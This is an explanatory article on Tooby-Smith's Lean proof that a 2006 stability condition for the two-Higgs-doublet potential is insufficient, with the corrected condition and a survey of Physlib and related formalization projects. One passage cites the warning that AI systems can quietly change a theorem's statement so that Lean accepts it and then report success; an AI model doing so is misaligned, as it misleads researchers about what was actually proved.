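Tooby-Smith was not looking for mistakes when he started on the two-Higgs-doublet model. An early project page for HepLean, as Physlib was first called, lists the model among four extensions of the Standard Model on which work had begun. *How I Ended Up Talking Physics with a Theorem Prover*, a 2025 Imperial College London blog post, reports that he would join Bath that September and hoped to build a research group around the library. Tooby-Smith's *PhysLean* (2025), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 9 December, lists correctness, searchable results and a safer way of working with AI among the project's benefits, but does not mention errors in published papers.

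This aim explains the order of the work. In his slides of November 2026, Tooby-Smith distinguishes quick formalizations, which show that a particular result is correct, from building a standard library, whose entries should be readable, connected and reusable. Someone who only wanted to check Theorem 1 could have started there, but a library entry starts with the doublets, their gauge transformations and the variables K0 to K3, because later work on the model will need them whether or not the theorem holds.

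Much of this groundwork was in place by 19 February 2026, less than three weeks before the first version of his paper. PhysLean's *Documentation Verification Report* lists two definitions and 33 theorems for a file on the Gram matrix, the 2 × 2 matrix of inner products between the doublets. The matrix's diagonal entries are |Φ1|² and |Φ2|², and the off-diagonal entries are Φ1†Φ2 and its complex conjugate. K0 is the sum of the diagonal entries, and K0² − K1² − K2² − K3² is four times the determinant.

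Among the 33 theorems are the two results from the appendix of the 2006 paper: every allowed set of K's comes from some pair of doublets, and two pairs with the same K's differ only by a gauge transformation. The listing also gives the earlier results on which each proof depends, which is enough to reconstruct the method for the second. A gauge transformation first turns Φ1 into (|Φ1|, 0). A change of phase that leaves this doublet alone then makes the lower component of Φ2 real and non-negative, so that

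Φ2 = (Φ1†Φ2/|Φ1|, √D/|Φ1|),

where D is the determinant of the Gram matrix. Everything in this standard form depends on the Gram matrix alone. Two pairs with the same Gram matrix therefore have the same standard form, and a gauge transformation connects them. (If Φ1 is zero, the argument starts from Φ2 instead.) For the first step, the proof reuses a result on single Higgs doublets that the library already contained. Up to this point, the 2006 paper had passed.

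### Where the proof gets stuck

The trouble comes with stability. Tooby-Smith's paper has 30 numbered snippets of code, each linked to the library. They print the statements and replace the proofs by dots. Snippet 20 expresses stability in terms of size and direction, with `massTermReduced` for J2 and `quarticTermReduced` for J4:

```lean
lemma potentialIsStable_iff_exists_forall_forall_reduced
    (P : PotentialParameters) :
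    PotentialIsStable P ↔
      ∃ c ≤ 0, ∀ K0 : ℝ, ∀ k : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3),
        0 < K0 → ‖k‖ ^ 2 ≤ 1 →
        c ≤ K0 * massTermReduced P k
            + K0 ^ 2 * quarticTermReduced P k := by ...
```

The potential with parameters P is stable if and only if there is a number c ≤ 0 such that K0·J2(k) + K0²·J4(k) is at least c for every positive K0 and every k in the ball. The condition c ≤ 0 covers the case of zero field, where V = 0 and k is undefined.

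This lemma is correct. Maniatis and colleagues then replaced its right-hand side with condition C. Justifying this replacement in Lean requires proving that stability implies condition C and that condition C implies stability.

Snippet 22 contains the first as two short lemmas. If condition C failed in some direction k, a large enough K0 would make V less than any proposed c. The argument works because c and k are fixed before K0 is chosen.

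The proof of the converse fails at its first step. To prove a statement that begins with `∃ c`, the author must supply c before taking an arbitrary K0 and k and showing that the inequality holds. Condition C gives a bound for each direction, which is zero where J2 is not negative and −J2²/(4·J4) elsewhere. But this expression depends on k, which has not been introduced when Lean requires c. The author needs a single number that works for the whole ball, and for some potentials no such number exists.

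This difficulty is hard to overlook in a Lean editor. Abramov (2025) explains in *The Math Is Haunted*, written for programmers, that a panel beside the code displays the current goal, the statement the user still has to prove. The user can postpone the work by writing `sorry`, which closes any goal, true or false, so a proof that contains it establishes nothing. The 2006 paper covers the same step with the words "in all possible directions", which can mean either that each direction has its own bound or that one bound holds for all of them.

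Tooby-Smith's failure to prove the goal could have been due to a lack of skill, but his counterexample ruled that out. Nobody had given him a reason to expect a counterexample. By contrast, the earlier Lean project that he cites for minor imprecisions, *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025), concerned a theorem whose original proof already had a known gap. That theorem is about telling quantum states apart.

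A less faithful translation could have hidden the error. The reverse implication becomes provable if J2 ≥ 0 in condition C is changed back to J2 > 0, which Maniatis and colleagues had in their first version. Someone who only wanted code that compiles might have made this change, assumed it was a harmless fix, and reported that the paper had passed.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that AI systems can easily alter a text's meaning in this way when success means only that Lean accepts the result. Tooby-Smith wrote his code without extensive use of AI, so a physicist was comparing the paper with the code as he wrote it. This approach also suits the kind of library he describes in his slides, which people should be able to read and trust. But a careful AI system told to keep the statement exactly as printed would have run into the same unprovable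 goal.

### Inputs and results

Tooby-Smith labels the links in his text as inputs or results. An input is something he typed in because physics, or his own choice, requires it, so readers have to judge for themselves whether it is right. A result comes with a proof. The snippets run as follows:

| Snippets | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–16 | The doublets, the K's, the parameters, the potential and the definition of stability, with results about them |
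| 17 | Stability in terms of the K's |
| 18–20 | J2 and J4, and stability in terms of them |
| 21 | A correct replacement for condition C |
| 22 | Stability implies condition C |
| 23 | The parameters of the counterexample |
| 24–29 | Its potential, its instability, and its J2 and J4 |
| 30 | An unstable potential that satisfies condition C |

The main physical inputs are few. A `TwoHiggsDoublet` is a pair Φ1 and Φ2, each consisting of two complex numbers. It represents the fields at one point, not throughout space, which is all that a question about the potential needs. `PotentialParameters` holds the fourteen real parameters, and another definition builds V from them. Then comes stability, which amounts to this:

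```lean
def PotentialIsStable (P : PotentialParameters) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

`Prop` means that the definition gives a proposition, something that can be true or false. The second line means that there is a real number c such that, for every pair of doublets H, the potential at H is at least c.

The order of the quantifiers matters here too. With `∀ H` before `∃ c`, every potential would count as stable, because c could be chosen for each H as the value of the potential at that H. Lean would still accept the definition. A reader who wants to rely on the later lemmas therefore has to read this line and the definition of V, and compare both with a physics text. To make that easier, Physlib requires a physics explanation for each definition, and according to Tooby-Smith, its reviewers judge whether the physics is right as well as the mathematics.

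Some definitions need less trust than others. Condition C is a statement about the functions J2 and J4, so a mistake in their definitions, in snippets 18 and 19, would matter. But the lemma in snippet 20 relates both functions to the potential. If Tooby-Smith had left out the factor 2 in 2η·k, for instance, he would have had to prove that a different function of K0 and k determines stability, which is impossible because that is false for some parameters.

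Snippet 17 does the same job one stage earlier, restating stability as a condition on all K's in the cone instead of all pairs of doublets. A lower bound that holds for all the K's also holds for all the doublets, because every pair of doublets gives K's in the cone. The converse needs the theorem from the 2006 appendix that every point of the cone comes from some pair of doublets.

### The refutation in code

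Only the last eight snippets concern the counterexample. Snippet 23 sets its parameters, and snippet 24 derives the formula for the potential V from them. Snippets 25 and 26 prove the two facts that make V look safe: its quartic part is never negative, and its quadratic part is zero wherever the quartic part is zero.

Snippet 27 proves that the potential is nevertheless unstable. Stability means that some c lies below every value of V, so the proof must show that for every c there are doublets with V < c. It takes an arbitrary c and constructs doublets for which V = −(|c| + 1), which is less than c whatever the sign of c.

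Snippets 28 and 29 compute J2 and J4. They look slightly different from the formulas on paper because Lean numbers the components of a vector from zero: J2 = k2 appears as `k 1`, and J4 = (1 − k1)² as `(1 - k 0) ^ 2`. The last snippet puts everything together:

```lean
lemma forall_reduced_exists_not_potentialIsStable :
    ∃ P, ¬ PotentialIsStable P ∧
      (∀ k : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3), ‖k‖ ^ 2 ≤ 1 →
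        0 ≤ quarticTermReduced P k ∧
        (quarticTermReduced P k = 0 →
          0 ≤ massTermReduced P k)) := by ...
```

The symbol `¬` means "not", `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies". So there are parameters P whose potential is not stable even though, for every k in the ball, J4 is not negative and J2 is not negative wherever J4 is zero. The part after the first `∧` restates condition C.

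To prove the lemma, Tooby-Smith uses the parameters from snippet 23 as P. Snippet 27 shows that P gives an unstable potential, and the formulas for J2 and J4 show in a few lines that P satisfies condition C. Together with snippet 22, this proves in Lean that condition C is necessary for stability but not sufficient.

The lemma's statement includes only the claim that suitable parameters exist, not the counterexample's values, so a reader need not trust snippet 23, even though it is an input. If Tooby-Smith had mistyped one of the λ's and the proof had still gone through, he would have found a different counterexample. The reader does have to trust the general definition of the potential, because an error there could make the lemma a true statement about some other theory.

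### What Lean did not check

Tooby-Smith refutes condition C formally, then argues in prose that Theorem 1 also fails because it is a reworking of that condition. He does not formalize the theorem itself, saying this would add "little benefit".

That is a reasonable choice, though the lemma proves slightly less than the headline claims. Closing that gap in Lean would require defining the functions f and g, the set I with its special rule for eigenvalues, and the signs that lead to each result. Most of the work would be transcribing the theorem, and readers would also have to check the transcription against the original. For this one potential, the short hand calculation is enough to show that the theorem gives the wrong result.

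A paper and its code can differ much more than this. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, reports that the code for around 38 out of 290 does not even state the paper's main theorem.

Nor does Lean check the formulas printed next to the code, and one of Tooby-Smith's changed between the two versions of his paper. For the proof of instability, the text gives the doublets in terms of an angle t and states the resulting potential as

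V = −1/(4 tan² t).

This value belongs to the direction k = (1 − t sin t, −t cos t, 0), which lies at distance t from the troublesome point (1, 0, 0). There J2 = −t cos t and J4 = t² sin² t, so the lowest V on the ray, −J2²/(4·J4), is exactly the value stated. V reaches it only at K0 = −J2/(2·J4), which is cos t/(2t sin² t). The two doublets have equal lengths on this ray, so each has half of K0 as its squared length, and the factor in front of both should be

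√(cos t/(4t sin² t)).

The version of 21 April 2026 has this factor. The version of 9 March had sin t instead of sin² t, which makes the fields too small. For c = −100, the proof needs fields with V = −101, but on the same ray the March factor gives a V of only about −9.8, which is not below c.

The slip did not affect the lemma, because Lean checks the doublets in the code, and the formula in the article is a separate copy that someone has to keep correct by hand. Bastounis and colleagues point out that when the code of an AI-written proof is accepted, the prose argument beside it may still be wrong. The same applies to formulas that a physicist types out himself.

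## The corrected theorem and its effect on Higgs physics

The 2006 condition lacks a limit on how deep V can dip, and Tooby-Smith adds one. His corrected condition, which he has proved in Lean, is that the potential is stable exactly when there is a constant M ≥ 0 such that, for every k with |k| ≤ 1,

J4(k) ≥ 0, and if J2(k) < 0 then J2(k)² ≤ M·J4(k).

M may depend on the parameters of the potential but not on k.

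### Why the condition works

Where J4 is positive and J2 is negative, completing the square in K0 gives −J2²/(4·J4) as the lowest V on the ray. If an M exists such that J2² ≤ M·J4 wherever J2 is negative, this value is never below −M/4. J4 cannot be zero where J2 is negative, because the inequality would then require J2² ≤ 0. Where J2 is not negative, V is at least zero. So −M/4 is a lower bound on V in every direction.

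For the converse, suppose V never falls below −c, for some c ≥ 0. Then condition C holds, because stability requires it. So if J2 is negative at some k, J4 is positive there, and V reaches −J2²/(4·J4) on that ray. This value is at least −c, so J2² ≤ 4c·J4, and M = 4c meets the condition. Tooby-Smith therefore writes the constant as 4c.

The proof also shows that the greatest lower bound of the potential V is −M/4, where M is the smallest constant that works.

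In the counterexample, the lowest V on the ray with angle θ is −¼·cot²(θ/2), so M would have to be at least cot²(θ/2). This is about 399 for θ = 0.1 and 39,999 for θ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as θ shrinks, so no M works. The potential with the same J2 = k2 but J4 = 1 − k1 does satisfy the condition. Since k2² ≤ 1 − k1² in the ball, its ratio J2²/J4 = k2²/(1 − k1) is at most 1 + k1, which is less than 2. So M = 2 works and gives a lower bound of −½, the same as in the earlier calculation.

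The corrected condition is simpler than the definition of stability because it doesn't involve K0. But it still requires a suitable constant to exist, which the 2006 condition had seemed to make unnecessary.

### The authors' own correction

Maniatis and colleagues have rewritten their stability section around five cases:

| Case | Behaviour of J4 and J2 in the ball | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | J4 is negative at some k | Unstable |
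| (b.1) | J4 is never negative, but at some k it is zero and J2 is negative | Unstable |
| (b.2) | J4 is positive everywhere | Stable, strong sense |
| (b.3) | J4 is zero at some k, and J2 is positive at all of them | Stable, weak sense |
| (b.4) | J4 is zero at some k, J2 is never negative at these points, and at one or more of them J2 is also zero | Stable only if one constant C gives J2² ≤ C·J4 wherever J2 is negative and J4 positive |

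The last row is the marginal case, and its extra requirement is the "missing condition" in their footnote. They prove it from the same formula for the lowest value of V on a ray.

The two repairs are equivalent. If Tooby-Smith's condition holds, then J4 is never negative, and J2 is not negative where J4 is zero, which rules out (a) and (b.1). In the marginal case, his M serves as C. Conversely, C serves as M in the marginal case, and in the strong and weak cases an M always exists because J4 stays above some positive number wherever J2 is negative. Maniatis and colleagues also give a compact version without cases, which is Tooby-Smith's condition rearranged. It requires every k to satisfy either J4 ≥ 0 and J2 ≥ 0, or J2² ≤ C·J4.

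Theorem 1 has changed less. It still uses the set I and the signs of f and g, but where it used to classify a potential as marginally stable, the text now reads that the marginal case "is not decided by this criterion alone" and refers to the condition on J2²/J4. The next sentence of the paper still describes the result as "a complete characterisation" of stability. This is true only with the extra condition, which covers infinitely many directions, so in the marginal case the theorem no longer provides the finite test that made it attractive.

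The journal received the *Correction* on 16 April 2026, 38 days after the first version of Tooby-Smith's paper, and accepted it on 15 June, three weeks before it appeared online. The revised manuscript is undated, but it cites Tooby-Smith's paper, so it must be later than 9 March. In his second version, dated 21 April, Tooby-Smith thanks the four physicists for helpful discussions.

### Which results survive

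The theorem's results for the other cases stand, as do all conclusions that depend only on the quartic part. Tooby-Smith points out that many authors consider only this part when they discuss stability, and he does not expect a large impact on later work.

The paper's results on symmetry breaking and particle masses also hold, because they concern V at and near its lowest point. From the fifth section of the revised text onwards, Maniatis and colleagues consider only potentials that are stable in the strong or weak sense. In these, V rises to infinity for large fields, so a lowest point exists. They find the stationary points of V, identify the one that can serve as the vacuum, and expand V around it to obtain the masses.

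They have good reason to leave out the marginal case, since a marginal potential can have a lower bound and still have no vacuum. The potential with J4 = 1 − k1 is an example. Its lowest value on the ray with angle θ is −(1 + cos θ)/4, which approaches −½ as θ shrinks but never reaches it. This value occurs at K0 = ½·cot(θ/2), which grows without limit as θ shrinks. Larger fields always allow a slightly lower energy, so there is no state of lowest energy. The 2006 theorem gave the right answer about this potential's stability, but a physicist looking for a realistic model would still have had to reject the potential.

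The simplest supersymmetric model deserves a separate check, because its quartic part always vanishes in some directions. It is marginal if ξ0 = √(ξ1² + ξ2²). In that case the terms ξ0 + ξ1k1 + ξ2k2 cannot add up to a negative number inside the ball, so J2 is at least ξ3k3. Wherever J2 is negative, J2² is therefore at most ξ3²k3². The quartic function is

J4 = p(1 − k1² − k2²) + q·k3² ≥ (p + q)·k3²,

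because 1 − k1² − k2² is at least k3² in the ball. So M = ξ3²/(p + q) works for all masses on the boundary, and the potential is stable there. In the best-known model with such flat directions, the faulty part of the theorem would have given the right answer.

### Why parameter scans rarely meet the problem

A potential is marginal only if its parameters satisfy at least two exact equations: the minimum of J4 must be zero, and so must the minimum of J2 at the points where J4 is zero. Parameters drawn at random from continuous ranges have no chance of satisfying either, except by a coincidence of rounding. A symmetry can impose the first equation, as supersymmetry does, but the masses must still satisfy the second. The boundary matters more in pen-and-paper work, where an author may set parameters to zero or to each other for convenience. Tooby-Smith's counterexample, in which every λ is 2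 or −2, is a potential of this kind.

Physicists who run scans also tolerate much larger errors. *Assessing boundedness from below in the Z2 × Z2-symmetric three-Higgs-doublet model* (Jurčiukonis, Lavoura and Milagre, 2026) studies a model for which nobody has an exact test. It presents necessary conditions that together classify about 99.999% of potentials correctly, and a faster neural network that classifies close to 99.9% correctly. The network's error rate of about one in a thousand is acceptable for many purposes, and it is far higher than the 2006 theorem's would be in a random scan.

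The same paper shows that the finding has begun to affect practice. Jurčiukonis and colleagues require the quartic part to be strictly positive. In a footnote citing Tooby-Smith, they explain that allowing it to be zero would also require checking that the quadratic part is not negative wherever the quartic part is zero, which "may be tricky". This choice excludes potentials that are stable only in the weak sense, such as the supersymmetric one. For the general two-doublet model, they credit the exact conditions on the quartic part to a 2015 paper by Ivanov and Silva, not to the 2006 paper.

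Pena-Vico, Quezada-Calonge and Sanz-Cillero (2026), in *Theoretical constraints on beyond Standard Model extensions of the Higgs potential*, also use strict inequalities on the quartic parameters and cite the 2006 paper among the sources. The error does not affect these inequalities, so it cannot affect their main physical result either, a range of about 740 to 990 GeV for the masses of the additional Higgs particles at one choice of the other parameters.

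In an appendix they do look at the boundary, for a potential with a symmetry that removes λ6, λ7 and m12². With x and y for the suitably rescaled squared lengths of the two doublets, the potential at the boundary is

V = −σ1x − σ2y + ½(x − y)²

in the directions where the quartic part can vanish, with σ1 and σ2 standing for the masses. On the ray x = y only −(σ1 + σ2)x is left. Pena-Vico and colleagues require this to increase, so σ1 + σ2 must be negative. They consider one ray at a time, as the 2006 paper did, but the strict inequality makes the argument safe, because it is the condition for weak stability. It is slightly stricter than necessary. If σ1 + σ2 = 0, V depends only on x − y and never falls below −σ1²/2.

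### The same claim for three or more doublets

Two of the four authors later extended the method to larger models and repeated the faulty step. Maniatis and Nachtmann (2014), in *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general three-Higgs-doublet model*, again write V as K0·J2 + K0²·J4, with k now an eight-component vector. In the text as it stood in 2015, they call condition C "necessary and sufficient" for at least marginal stability and justify it in almost the same words as in 2006. Maniatis and Nachtmann (2015), in *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general n-Higgs-doublet model*, make the same claim for any number of doublets, with the same justification.

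A small addition to the counterexample shows that both claims are false. With a third doublet Φ3, take

V = 2 Im(Φ1†Φ2) + |Φ1 − Φ2|⁴ + |Φ3|⁴.

The quartic part is never negative, and it is zero only if Φ1 = Φ2 and Φ3 = 0. The quadratic part is then zero too, so condition C holds. But setting Φ3 = 0 gives the old potential, which has no lower bound. Each further doublet can enter the same way, through its own fourth power.

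The error again does little damage. Maniatis and Nachtmann illustrate their three-doublet method with two simple potentials, one stable in the strong sense and the other in the weak sense, and the error affects neither. The same repair also works, because completing the square doesn't require the directions k to form a ball. It is enough to let k range over the directions that exist in the larger model.

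### Can the condition be simpler?

Tooby-Smith believes it is an open question whether the corrected condition can be reduced further, and he invites readers to try.

A simpler condition must exist, in the sense of one without the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, a result in mathematical logic, covers statements about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities, the words "and", "or" and "not", and these quantifiers. It says that each such statement has an equivalent without quantifiers. For example, the test for a single doublet, "there is a c such that c ≤ a·s + b·s² for every s ≥ 0", is equivalent to "b > 0, or b = 0 and a ≥ 0". The stability of the two-doublet potential is also a statement of this kind, so some combination of polynomial conditions on its fourteen parameters determines whether the potential is stable.

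But the theorem does not guarantee that these conditions are short enough to use in practice. Algorithms can find them in principle, but their worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Replacing the two doublets with suitable combinations of them makes the matrix E diagonal and removes three parameters, leaving eleven.

The functions in Theorem 1 are in fact enough for one. In the marginal case, let u be the member of the set I at which f(u) = 0. Then the potential is stable unless all three of the following hold:

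- u is an eigenvalue of E;
- f′(u) = 0;
- ξ⊥, the part of ξ along the eigenvectors for u, is not zero.

These are the cases where the 2006 test multiplied a non-zero rate of change by a zero distance. Neither Tooby-Smith nor Maniatis and colleagues state this rule. Unlike the corrected condition, it has no Lean proof, but the argument for it is short.

Let k* be a point where J4 is zero. It is a lowest point of J4 in the ball, so u is not positive and E − u has no negative eigenvalue (a standard fact about quadratic functions on a ball). For every k in the ball,

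J4(k) = (k − k*)·(E − u)(k − k*) − u(1 − |k|²),

and neither term is negative. Now split k into a part along the eigenvectors for u and a part perpendicular to them, and let δ be the distance between the perpendicular parts of k and k*. Then J4 is at least q·δ², where q is the smallest positive eigenvalue of E − u.

J2 can be negative for two reasons. The change in the perpendicular part lowers it by at most |ξ|·δ. The part along the eigenvectors has length at most √f′(u) where J4 is zero, and at most √(f′(u) + 2δ) elsewhere, because k must stay in the ball. This additional length lowers J2 by at most

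|ξ⊥|·(√(f′(u) + 2δ) − √f′(u)).

This is at most |ξ⊥|·δ/√f′(u) if f′(u) is positive, and zero if ξ⊥ is zero. In both cases J2 is at least a fixed multiple of −δ. Since J4 is at least q·δ², a constant M exists and the potential is stable.

If f′(u) is zero but ξ⊥ is not, moving by an angle θ from k* along the surface, in the direction opposite to ξ⊥, changes J2 by about −|ξ⊥|·θ. But δ is about θ²/2, and J4 is proportional to θ⁴. The ratio J2²/J4 therefore grows without limit as θ approaches zero, and the potential is unstable.

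The rule gives the right answer for the three marginal potentials above:

| Potential | u | Eigenvalue of E? | f′(u) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample, J4 = (1 − k1)² | 0 | Yes | 0, with ξ⊥ ≠ 0 | Unstable |
| J4 = 1 − k1 | −½ | No | 0 | Stable |
| Supersymmetric model on its boundary | −p | Yes | 1 | Stable |

It also shows that the wrong answers were rare. For u to be an eigenvalue of E in the set I, η must have no component along the corresponding eigenvectors. A wrong answer also requires f(u) = 0, f′(u) = 0 and a lowest J2 of zero, so at least four equations must hold exactly, whereas a marginal potential generally requires only two.

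A program still has to find the roots of a polynomial numerically, and an explicit formula in the λ's and masses would be more convenient. The argument also does not extend to three or more doublets, where the possible directions no longer fill a ball. Jurčiukonis and colleagues report that physicists have not found exact conditions on the couplings for the general three-doublet model, even for its quartic part alone, which has 45 real parameters.

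## Physlib and other libraries of machine-checked physics

Tooby-Smith's code assumes the two-doublet potential rather than deriving it from more basic principles. In mathematics, Lean's users can trace every theorem back to a few axioms of logic, but physics has no agreed list of axioms from which all its results follow. Physicists do not even agree on a definition of quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model.

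Physlib therefore does not try to axiomatize physics. Tooby-Smith explains that contributors start with whatever assumptions suit the problem, as they would in a paper, and prove what follows from them. Someone may later derive those assumptions from more fundamental ones, which then support the existing results too. In *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics* (2025), Tooby-Smith grants that axioms are the most natural starting point, but argues that requiring physicists to start there would greatly limit what they can formalize now.

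### An example: how quarks mix

The weak nuclear force can turn an up, charm or top quark into a down, strange or bottom quark. The strengths of these nine transitions form a 3 × 3 matrix of complex numbers, the Cabibbo–Kobayashi–Maskawa (CKM) matrix. Tooby-Smith's *HepLean* (2024), the paper that introduced the library, defines a CKM matrix as any 3 × 3 unitary matrix, as a paper on quark mixing might.

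Physicists can change the phase of each quark field without changing the physics. This multiplies every row and every column of the matrix by a phase, so the code treats two matrices as equivalent if such changes turn one into the other. A measurable quantity must be the same for equivalent matrices. One example is the complex Jarlskog invariant,

V_us · V_cb · V_ub* · V_cs*,

where the letters name the quarks (u for up, s for strange and so on) and the star means complex conjugation. Each quark appears once with a star and once without, so all the phases cancel. The library contains a proof of this. It also contains a proof that every CKM matrix is equivalent to one in a standard form, which depends on three angles θ12, θ13 and θ23 and one phase δ. Multiplying out the invariant in that form gives its imaginary part as

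sin θ12 · cos θ12 · sin θ23 · cos θ23 · sin θ13 · cos² θ13 · sin δ.

This number measures the CP violation that comes from quark mixing, and it is zero if δ is zero.

In the Standard Model, the CKM matrix comes from the way quarks get their masses from the Higgs field. Finding the quarks with definite masses takes one set of unitary matrices for the up-type quarks and another for the down-type quarks. The CKM matrix is a product of two of these matrices, so it is also unitary. If a contributor formalized this derivation, the unitarity of the CKM matrix would become a theorem instead of an assumption, and nobody would have to redo the proofs about phases and angles. The library also took the potential of a single Higgs doublet as an input, and Tooby-Smith suggests that a later contributor could derive its form from gauge symmetry.

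### From HepLean to PhysLean

*Computer-assisted proofs in LEAN4*, a Groningen bachelor's thesis (Nijholt 2025), dates the start of HepLean to 2024, when Tooby-Smith was at Cornell University. Tyler Josephson's group had already used Lean in 2022 to formalize two theories of how gas molecules stick to surfaces, along with Boyle's law and the equations of motion from elementary mechanics. One of the surface theories, BET, adds up an infinite geometric series, and in Lean, the usual formula for the sum requires a proof that the series converges. The group had to state mathematical conditions that the original publications had left out. They also proposed a Lean library for all the sciences, and Tooby-Smith presented HepLean as a step towards it for high-energy physics.

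HepLean first covered CKM matrices, Higgs physics, and the conditions that particle charges must meet for a quantum theory to be consistent. Its stated aims already included making papers easier to check, as well as teaching.

Tooby-Smith argues that Mathlib would not have suited this material because its maintainers want very general results, and this is a study of one particular matrix from particle physics. Mathlib also has no place for the physical explanation that a physicist needs beside each definition. By September 2025 the physics library was called PhysLean and also covered quantum mechanics and condensed matter. Nijholt counted more than 20 active contributors and nearly 100,000 lines of code.

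### The generalized quantum Stein's lemma

The other half of today's Physlib grew out of work on a single theorem, the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. In the ordinary version, an experimenter receives many copies of a quantum state and has to decide whether it is ρ or σ. Suppose ρ is a photon with vertical polarization and σ is one with random polarization. A vertical photon always passes a vertical filter, and a random one passes half the time, so the chance that n random photons all pass is 2⁻ⁿ. In general, if the experimenter accepts a fixed risk of wrongly rejecting ρ, the smallest possible chance of mistaking σ for ρ shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy of the two states. For the photons, D is log 2.

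The generalized lemma replaces σ with a set of alternatives, in which the n copies need not be independent. If the set contains all states without entanglement, for example, the lemma gives the rate at which a test can establish that a source produces entangled states.

Physicists published a proof in 2010, and in 2023 others found a serious gap in it without using a proof assistant. Hayashi and Yamasaki presented a new proof in 2024, which Meiburg and colleagues then checked by formalizing it in Lean. Meiburg's group chose this proof over another recent one because it needs only finite-dimensional spaces, which Mathlib covers better than infinite-dimensional ones.

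Most of the imprecisions they found arise because relative entropy can be infinite. At one point the 2024 proof subtracts one relative entropy from another and then cancels terms, which fails if both are infinite because ∞ − ∞ has no definite value. Meiburg and colleagues rearranged the argument to use only sums. Elsewhere, the proof starts with any sequence of states and repeatedly shrinks the gap between two quantities by a fixed factor. An infinite gap would stay infinite, so the proof has to start with a sequence whose gap is finite. Such a sequence is easy to find, but this requirement was missing from the text.

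Lean exposed the faulty subtraction only because Meiburg and colleagues had followed textbooks in defining relative entropy as infinite where the usual formula breaks down. In such cases Mathlib usually assigns a harmless number such as zero, which makes proofs easier, but the group notes that it could not have caught the error that way.

When they reported the work in October 2025, their proof still assumed a few standard facts, including the data-processing inequality (no physical operation can make two states easier to tell apart). Their library, Lean-QuantumInfo, contained more than 1,000 theorems by then.

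### The merger and the present library

In February 2026, Tooby-Smith wrote in *PhysLean moving again*, on the Lean community's forum, that PhysLean would join Lean-QuantumInfo to prevent fragmentation. One user asked why two libraries with so little overlap should not stay separate, as many Python packages do. Meiburg agreed that they shared no code but thought they should share definitions, such as those for Hilbert spaces, the vector spaces of quantum theory. He thought Mathlib had succeeded because it was one tightly integrated library. He added that small independent physics projects had already duplicated work and produced incompatible definitions.

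The merger followed in March, according to Physlib's notice *Quantum Information in Lean* on the old project's page. The merger is still far from complete. Physlib describes the two parts as "essentially disjoint halves", with separate conventions and review norms.

Tooby-Smith's slides of November 2026 give the size of the part that was PhysLean:

| Area | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Relativity | 27,545 |
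| Quantum field theory | 20,162 |
| Particles | 19,104 |
| Space and time | 16,069 |
| Mathematics | 15,795 |
| Quantum mechanics | 13,057 |
| Classical mechanics | 11,784 |
| Electromagnetism | 9,442 |
| String theory | 5,285 |
| Units | 4,076 |
| Ten smaller areas | 11,806 |
| **Total** | **154,125** |

That is over 50% more than in September 2025. The code contains more than 7,900 theorems and lemmas, and 120 people have contributed to the project. The amount of code in each field probably depends more on who has volunteered than on what physicists work on. Condensed matter, one of the largest branches of physics, has about 1,000 lines, thermodynamics has 432 and optics has 48.

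Anyone can submit or review code. The project accepts only mainstream physics, requires a physical explanation for every file and definition, and asks for small contributions because they are easier to review. About five new submissions arrive each day, and 78 were open at the time of the slides.

### A quantum field theory in Lean

The largest recent project outside Physlib is a construction of a quantum field. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, treated the simplest case, a free field, whose particles have mass but do not interact. They worked in the Euclidean version of the theory, which treats time as a fourth dimension of space. A quantum field then becomes a random one. Physicists give each configuration φ of the field the weight e^(−S), where

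S = ½ ∫ ((∂φ)² + m²φ²) d⁴x.

This defines an ordinary probability distribution on a finite grid of points, but not in continuous spacetime. The weight has to multiply a uniform measure, which is a notion of volume on the space of all configurations, and no useful one exists there.

The formal proof instead starts from the covariance, which describes how strongly the field's values at two points are correlated, and gives the Fourier transform that a Gaussian distribution with this covariance would have. Minlos' theorem then guarantees that exactly one such distribution exists. The rest of the proof shows that the distribution satisfies five axioms from a textbook by Glimm and Jaffe. These include symmetry under rotations and shifts, and a positivity condition that physicists need to recover a quantum theory in ordinary time from the random field. The project did not include the Osterwalder–Schrader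 reconstruction theorem, which is used for this last step.

AI coding assistants wrote most of the code. The first release assumed three known theorems without proof, including Minlos's theorem, but the group and other Lean users have since proved each one or removed the need for it.

Douglas and colleagues made an early mistake in their definition of the covariance. They used a standard physics formula, an integral over all momenta, but a mathematician who joined the project noticed that this integral does not converge absolutely. Mathlib assigns such integrals the value zero. A Gaussian field with zero covariance is zero everywhere and satisfies all five axioms, so Lean could have accepted a proof about this trivial field. The group switched to an equivalent formula without this problem.

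In *Formalization of QFT?*, the physicist and blogger Peter Woit (2026) argues that this was the wrong thing to prove, though he does not dispute the proof. He points out that nobody seriously doubted the original argument. He also objects to the proof's definition of a quantum field as a probability distribution. This definition does not fit the gauge and matter fields of the Standard Model, and its only known interacting examples have two or three spacetime dimensions. He thinks progress requires a new definition of quantum field theory, and that formalizing the consequences of the old one is a "blind alley".

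Several experts replied under his post. Erhard Seiler, who has written a monograph on the subject, agreed that the Glimm–Jaffe axioms are more restrictive than the alternatives, but noted that matter fields often cause no difficulty. Yoh Tanimoto thought the difficulty in four dimensions is technical and does not show the standard axioms are wrong. Another commenter, A.J., praised the formal proof of Minlos' theorem, which much of mathematics uses.

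That last point weakens Woit's criticism, since a proof of Minlos' theorem remains useful whatever definition of a quantum field physicists eventually adopt. Douglas and colleagues also present the project as a test of whether such work is practical. But they chose this definition partly because Mathlib covers probability much better than operators on Hilbert spaces, which gives some support to Woit's worry. His argument also supports Physlib's policy of not tying itself to one set of axioms. In the abstract of a May talk, *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas (2026) lists the reconstruction theorem and an interacting theory in two dimensions as work in progress.

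### Quick formalizations and a standard library

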